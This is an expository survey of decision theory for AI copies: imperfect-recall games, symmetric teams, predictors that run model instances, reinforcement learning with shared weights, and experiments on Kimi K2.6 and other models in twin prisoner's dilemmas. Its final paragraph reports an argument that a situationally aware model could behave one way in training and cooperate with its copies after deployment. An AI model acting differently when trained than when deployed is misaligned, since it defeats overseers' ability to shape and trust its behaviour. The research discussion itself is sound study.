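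On the halver's view, the driver was certain to reach an exit, so reaching one gives him no information about which route the trip will take. He still assigns probability p(1 − p) to getting home, as he did in the bar, and the value of a rule is again 4p − 3p². A halver who considers only the present act also needs a probability of being at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a way to get one by splitting each route's probability equally among the exits on it. The table shows which rule each combination favors and what that rule earns.

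| What the driver supposes he changes | Beliefs | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present act only | Thirder | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The present act only | Halver | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| The rule at both exits | Thirder | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| The rule at both exits | Halver | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Thirding works with single acts because a small change to a shared rule almost never changes more than one act per trip. Raising p by a hundredth makes the driver slightly more likely to continue on each visit, and the total effect is nearly the sum of the effects of changing his act at one exit at a time. The gain from one act, (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), multiplied by the expected number of visits, 1 + p, therefore equals the slope of the plan's value, 4 − 6p. Tewolde and colleagues prove the same relation for every one-player game of imperfect recall. A policy is therefore stable under changes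 to single acts if no small change to the shared rule would improve it at a rate greater than zero.

### Stable policies that are not the best

A large change to the shared rule can raise the payoff even when every small change lowers it. Suppose two copies get the same prompt and share a payoff. They get 2 if both answer A, 1 if both answer B, and 0 if their answers differ. An instance that expects the other copy to answer B gets 1 by answering B and 0 by answering A. So B is stable under local surgery, although setting the shared rule to A would double the payoff.

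If the shared rule is to answer A with probability p, then A is worth 2p to a single instance and B is worth 1 − p. A is the better answer if p is above 1/3, and B is better if p is below it. At 1/3 the two are worth the same, so this rule is stable too, although its average payoff of 2/3 is the lowest of any shared rule.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the theory does not require an instance to expect the other copy to answer B. An instance that expects the other copy to look for the best joint outcome will answer A, and this is stable as well. But the instance cannot get that expectation from comparing acts. If training has made B the copies' usual answer, and each instance knows this, local surgery gives neither a reason to switch.

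Intervening on the rule at one prompt can fail in the same way. Suppose the operator labels the prompts "copy 1" and "copy 2". The policy then has one entry for each prompt, and both are B. Changing either entry alone gives a mismatch and a payoff of 0, so neither change looks worthwhile. To get from B to A, the copies would have to consider changing both entries together, which means intervening on the whole policy. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example, in which a person makes two choices and has forgotten the first by the time he makes the second. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the evidential and causal approaches accept exactly the same policies if a player never meets the same situation twice in one play of the game.

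Tewolde and colleagues show, however, that finding the best whole policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Finding a policy that is stable under single acts is probably easier, and can be done by repeatedly adjusting the policy in the direction of steepest improvement.

Stability under single acts also has an advantage in games with several players, each made up of many instances. If each player can change its whole policy, every set of policies may leave some player with a reason to change. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the one-act approach to several players and prove that policies stable in this sense always exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) contains a similar result.

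### Teams that share a strategy

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study teams whose members all receive the same payoff and can trade places without changing it. They expect such symmetry to be common when AI agents have the same source code or learned parameters. They prove that if no small change to the members' shared strategy would raise the payoff, then no member acting alone can raise it by departing from that strategy, even by a large change.

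Their example has two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best shared strategy is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does.

The converse is false, because a strategy can be stable for each taxi alone without being the best shared strategy. If both groups are so large that each needs two taxis, the pair earns 1 for going to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again stable for each taxi alone, but it is now the worst shared strategy, with an average payoff of 0.5.

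The theorem depends on the common payoff. When a team's shared probability rises, the effect on the payoff is the sum of the effects of each member's change, which are equal by symmetry. So if a small change by one member would help, the same change by all of them would too. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the two effects on copy 1's payoff have opposite signs, so this reasoning fails.

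Even a good shared strategy may be worse than a division of labor. If Auto goes to work with probability 0.6 and Mobile with probability 0.4, the taxis earn 1.52, but they earn 2 if each always serves its own group. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of these games, the best shared strategies have this weakness exactly when they randomize. Two instances with the same weights and the same prompt can't divide the work this way, and intervening on their policy doesn't help, because any policy gives both the same rule. An operator can fix the problem by telling each instance which taxi it is.

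Trying to play different roles is not always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and nothing otherwise. With a shared strategy, their best attempt at the second outcome is for each to choose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise. This works only 39% of the time, so it is much better for all of them to choose a.

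### When the predictor runs a second instance

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the weights, local surgery favored taking both boxes. That verdict can change if the predictor runs the model instead. The predictor prompts one instance and fills the opaque box only if that instance takes one box. A second instance then gets the same prompt and faces the real boxes, and neither instance can tell which one it is.

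Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what CDT recommends if the instance thinks that both possibilities are equally likely. If it is the predictor's instance, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real one, the contents are fixed and taking one box costs it $1,000. The advantage of taking one box is therefore

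0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This calculation still intervenes on only one instance's output. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the probability of being the predictor's instance is more than one in 1,001. If we intervene on the shared policy instead, one-boxing is better by $999,000. That is twice its advantage under the one-instance intervention at even odds, because the policy sets both instances' outputs.

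The choice between thirding and halving can matter when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it runs the model and follows the result, and on heads it fills the box at random, so its prediction is right 75% of the time. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the instance the predictor runs, and a halver gives 1/4. With the usual prizes, both take one box. If the opaque box can hold only $2,500, the best policy is still to take one box, which earns $1,875 on average against $1,625 for taking both. Under local surgery, however, a thirder favors one box by $167, while a halver favors both boxes by $125.

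Cooper and colleagues also consider predictors that don't run the model. Perhaps an agent should think it might be the prediction if the prediction is bound to behave exactly as the agent does. They show that the method extends to many cases in which something else depends on the agent's policy, as long as small changes in the policy change that thing only slightly. In some cases where the dependence has a jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT accept the best policy.

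The earlier predictor, which leaves the box empty only if the weights two-box more than half the time, has such a jump, so the best policy against it is to toss a coin. An instance will accept a random choice only if both acts look equally good to it. For that to hold, it would have to change its probability of being inside the prediction whenever the amount of money in the boxes changed, but the amount of money is no evidence about where it is.

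The argument for one-boxing also depends on the instance's goals. The predictor's instance receives no money, so it has a reason to one-box only if it cares what the real instance gets. If each instance cares only about its own winnings, the predictor's instance has nothing at stake and the real one gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If the instance is equally likely to be either one, local surgery then favors taking both boxes by an expected $500.

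## Training shared weights with a separate reward for each copy

Developers can train a copy without first settling how it should deliberate. In *reinforcement learning*, a model acts and receives a reward, and the training program changes the weights so that acts with higher rewards become more likely. When two copies of a model play each other, every change to their shared weights affects both. The standard methods nevertheless assign each copy's act its reward as if the opponent were fixed, which is the same comparison as in local surgery.

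### From payoffs to updates

Suppose both copies cooperate with probability p, and the trainer uses REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods. After each run, REINFORCE changes p by a small step size, times the reward, times the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen act's probability grows with p. That rate is 1/p if the copy cooperated and −1/(1 − p) if it defected. The copy cooperates with probability p and defects with probability 1 − p, so these factors cancel on average. Apart from the step size, the expected push from one run is

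E[reward | the copy cooperated] − E[reward | the copy defected]

Both terms describe runs of the current weights, so the other copy cooperates with probability p in each. If each copy's reward is its own payoff, each run contributes a push of (2p − 1) − 2p = −1, the same one-point gap that do(A1 = a) gives. Both runs update the same weights, so the total push is −2, and p falls until the copies almost never cooperate.

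A neural network usually computes p from a score θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient for θ is then the gradient for p multiplied by p(1 − p), so learning is slow when p is near 0 or 1, but its direction stays the same. With a step size of 0.1, p takes about 133 updates to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A copy's average payoff in this game equals p, so it falls by the same amount.

The trainer could instead reward each copy with the sum of both payoffs. A copy that cooperates loses one point and the other copy gains two, so cooperating raises the sum by one whatever the other copy does. Each run contributes +1, for a total of +2, and p rises toward 1. The copies share their weights in both cases, so the different result comes from the reward.

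Training each copy on its own payoff leaves out two effects. Copy 1's expected payoff is 2p2 − p1. The cost comes from copy 1's own act, so copy 1's update includes it. The gain comes from copy 2's act, but copy 2's update counts only copy 2's payoff, so neither update includes the gain. Likewise, neither includes the two points that copy 1's act gives copy 2. Adding these two effects of +2 to the −2 from separate payoffs gives +2, which matches the summed reward.

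With a summed reward, training follows the gradient of the shared policy's value in small steps, so it can still end at a poor policy. In the earlier game with a shared payoff and two answers, A and B, copies that start by answering A less than a third of the time learn to always answer B, although always answering A would earn twice as much.

Separate payoffs can also produce cooperation if the trainer fixes the random numbers so that both copies always choose the same act, as a reader of a 2026 post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out. Cooperating then earns 1 and defecting earns 0, so each run pushes p up.

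The trainer could also vary the weights instead of the acts. In *evolution strategies*, a trainer makes slightly altered versions of the weights and shifts the weights toward the versions that score best. If each version plays against a copy of itself, one that cooperates a percentage point more often scores 0.01 more on average, so training increases cooperation. If each version plays against the unaltered weights, the same change lowers its score by 0.01. The result of the randomized trial with two checkpoints likewise depended on whether the engineer tossed one coin per pair or one per copy.

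### Where learning settles

Researchers had studied such learners before language models became common. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tests simple, unmodified learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners learned to maximize expected utility, and the paper concludes that the decisions an agent learns depend most on what the trainer rewards and how.

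In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied *value-based* learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings and use the estimates to choose. The rewards in their environments can depend on the learner's policy as well as its act. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every act the policy takes is the best one given how the environment responds to that policy.

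Suppose a value-based learner plays against a copy of itself and cooperates 90% of the time. Cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8, so the learner starts to defect more. Once it cooperates only 10% of the time, cooperating earns −0.8 on average and defecting earns 0.2, so defecting is still better by one point. Always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the policy, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor has done.

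Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that a learner sometimes cannot reach it and so never settles. For example, a predictor might hide a prize in one of two boxes, favoring the box that the policy is less likely to pick. A policy that prefers either box would do better by picking the other, so only a policy that picks each box half the time is ratifiable. A learner that nearly always picks the box with the higher estimated reward cannot stay at one half, so it switches between the boxes as its estimates change.

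*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats these results as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies directly. Its agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result, given its uncertainty. So far it handles only small problems, including Newcomb-like ones.

Rewards can also come from an overseer instead of directly from the game. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers agents that act to get a high score from an overseer. Two decision theories then matter, the agent's own and the one the overseer uses to compute the score. With the earlier weights that cooperate 90% or 10% of the time, an overseer who treats copy 1's act as evidence about copy 2 would score cooperating at 0.64 and defecting at 0.36, so training on those scores would favor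 cooperation. An overseer who looks at copy 2's answer before scoring copy 1 would always score defecting one point higher than cooperating.

### Kimi K2.6 in twin dilemmas

Unlike a simple value-based learner, a language model can state opinions about decision theory when asked. In August 2026, researchers tested whether training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 to defect against its copies also changes the opinions it states. They describe the experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*.

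The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two instances of Kimi that have the same weights and read the same text. In one, two vendors at a fair each choose whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and the payoffs depend on whether the poems mention a river. Many prompts used the payoffs of the running example, while others gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognized the kind of problem. The researchers chose prompts on which Kimi cooperated at different rates before training.

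At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. With a lone-defector payoff of 2, each cooperator gets (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47, each defector gets 24/15 = 1.6, and the group average is 0.75. Training therefore makes cooperative answers less likely and defecting ones more likely. A defector's grade is 17/15 higher than a cooperator's, however many answers cooperate. If all 16 answers agree, every grade equals the average, and the group doesn't make either choice more likely.

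Training converged in 70 steps. On the price-setting prompt, sample answers from steps 1 and 35 held the price on the grounds that the other vendor would reason identically. The sample from step 70 cut it sharply, on the grounds that both vendors would choose the dominant act because they were the same model.

The researchers then asked the model to name its favorite decision theory, sampling 1,000 answers. It chose causal decision theory (CDT) 3.4 times as often as before training. Its other answers were mostly theories such as functional decision theory (FDT), and seldom evidential decision theory (EDT).

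They also used DTBench, a set of decision theory questions that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. One part tests capability with questions that have correct answers. Another part measures attitudes with 130 questions and scores each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Some attitude questions ask what to do in a situation without naming any theory. DTBench has no category for FDT. One of its developers said that they had limited its initial scope and would like to add updatelessness.

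With training, 24 of Kimi's 130 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. One more changed from agreeing with neither to agreeing only with CDT. The net shift was about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had agreed only with EDT. Of the 24 answers, only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about stag hunts (games in which cooperating gives the best result if the others cooperate too) and 3 were abstract. So the change reached well beyond the games Kimi had trained on. Kimi's score on the capability questions barely changed.

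### Checks and caveats

The researchers checked whether the training had changed anything besides Kimi's view of decision theory. In an earlier run, Kimi had switched to CDT on a question about LessWrong, a forum where one-boxing is popular, and had dismissed the forum's users as amateurs. With about 1,000 samples before and after the final training run, the share of CDT answers to that question rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, though EDT was still the most likely answer. Kimi's remarks about LessWrong became slightly more negative on average, probably because answers that favor CDT tend to criticize the forum, with or without training. Its answers to about a dozen other questions about its general attitude showed no large changes, and it became less likely to call the forum's users systematically overconfident.

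In another check, Kimi's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Before training, it never said in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. After training, it said so in 18 of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that dilemma, it said no in all 20 attempts, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

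The researchers present their result as evidence that such an effect is possible, and they designed the experiment to make it easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train released models on games that directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general multi-agent training might push toward CDT only weakly, though there might be far more of it. They also say that training for particular views on decision theory could easily override the effect.

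Subtracting the group's average grade from each answer's grade does not change the direction of learning, though some readers objected that this comparison makes universal cooperation look no better than universal defection. When 90% of a large group cooperates, cooperators earn 0.8, defectors earn 1.8 and the average is 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from every grade still leaves defectors one point ahead and makes the updates less noisy.

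Another reader thought something must be wrong with a training method that lowers the average reward. The final policy, which always defects, does earn more against a fixed opponent. Against a copy that cooperates 90% of the time, it earns 1.8, while a policy that also cooperates 90% of the time earns 0.9. But the opponent changes with the policy, and once both copies always defect, both get 0. To improve how copies do against each other, a trainer could reward the team's total. A reply to this reader suggested that companies probably do this when they train groups of subagents.

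The researchers also discuss how a model might resist the push toward defection. Suppose it follows the policy it would want all its instances with the same context to follow. In the running example, it always cooperates, so training has no defecting answers to reinforce. But if a lone defector gets 4 points, the expected payoff is 3p − 2p², where p is the probability of cooperating, so the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. The quarter of its answers that defect receive higher grades, so training gradually moves the model to constant defection. The researchers suggest giving the model a tool that generates random numbers. If it always does the same thing after seeing a given number, training has no alternative act to reinforce.

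### Telling models how similar they are

In its training prompts, Kimi was told that the other player had the same weights. Agents in the wider world may only resemble each other, so in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

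| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never at 0% to always at 100%, becoming constant somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% of answers when the score was 80%, then fell to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed answers at every score, with a slow rise |

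Another model labeled the reasons given in the answers' written reasoning. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model, while concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not control, even when the score was 100%.

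Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would match their own act. In a related formal model by Kundu and colleagues, a player who considers changing strategy expects a similar player to make the same change with probability b. Mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome in their prisoner's dilemma if b is above one half. The same threshold applies to r, the probability that the partner shares copy 1's rule. Kundu and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist who takes the similarity to be mere correlation would defect at any score.

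Some models cooperated much less when the score measured differences instead of similarities, although the information was equivalent. Cooperation was also harder to achieve with more than two players. With more reasoning effort, the models' choices fitted the formal model better. But Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score was unavailable, so merely mentioning similarity had some effect.

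A more serious problem is that the source of the score had little effect on most models' choices. The ten sources tested included moral dilemmas, personality tests and Newcomb-like problems, but also random coin tosses and die rolls, which can't predict how a player will act. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized the last two as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Claude's odd decline in cooperation at high scores disappeared when the prompt named a source, and it then cooperated at high rates from a score of 60% upward.

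Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores between five of the models. Scores based on agreement on difficult exam questions were low, and the models defected almost every time. With scores from moral reasoning or personality tests, the models mostly cooperated and achieved about 72% of the best possible welfare. When the models judged one another's answers and reasoning, they found high similarity on every test, including the exam questions, where their answers often differed. A high score can therefore lead models to cooperate even when it isn't good evidence that the other player will cooperate.

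### From behavior to decision theory

A model that defects against its copy may not be following CDT. An evidential decision theorist who thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely also defects. For this agent, cooperating raises the chance that the copy cooperates from 1/3 to 2/3, which is less than the increase of 1/2 that the payoffs require. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* includes a prior with more weight near 0 and 1 that makes the agent exactly indifferent. We therefore can't tell from Kimi's defection after training which theory, if any, produced the choice.

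A model's stated opinions are also uncertain evidence. One commenter suggested that a model asked about decision theory may say what it expects the questioner to like, since people who ask about FDT often support it. Another thought that Kimi might simply associate defecting in a prisoner's dilemma with the name of CDT, in which case its answers could change without any general change in how it weighs causes and evidence. The shifts on questions about predictors and stag hunts suggest a broader change, but the 130 questions mostly measure what the model says it would do or endorse.

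More capable models have tended to favor EDT over CDT on such questions. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same pattern. In the Kimi researchers' comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favorite in all 100 samples. If companies trained heavily on separate rewards for competing copies, one might expect the opposite trend. One of DTBench's developers takes the results as a sign that companies are not yet doing much of this training. But companies might also be rewarding teams, or training models on particular views about decision theory, and the benchmark scores do not distinguish these explanations.

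A habit learned in training also may not carry over to later use. In the post that readers discussed at Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argued that models that seek reward are likely to behave as CDT recommends. A commenter replied that a model aware of its situation could follow FDT throughout. It could reason that its acts give no evidence about the other copy during training, when the random choices are independent, but do after deployment. Such a model would defect in the training games and might cooperate with its copies afterward.
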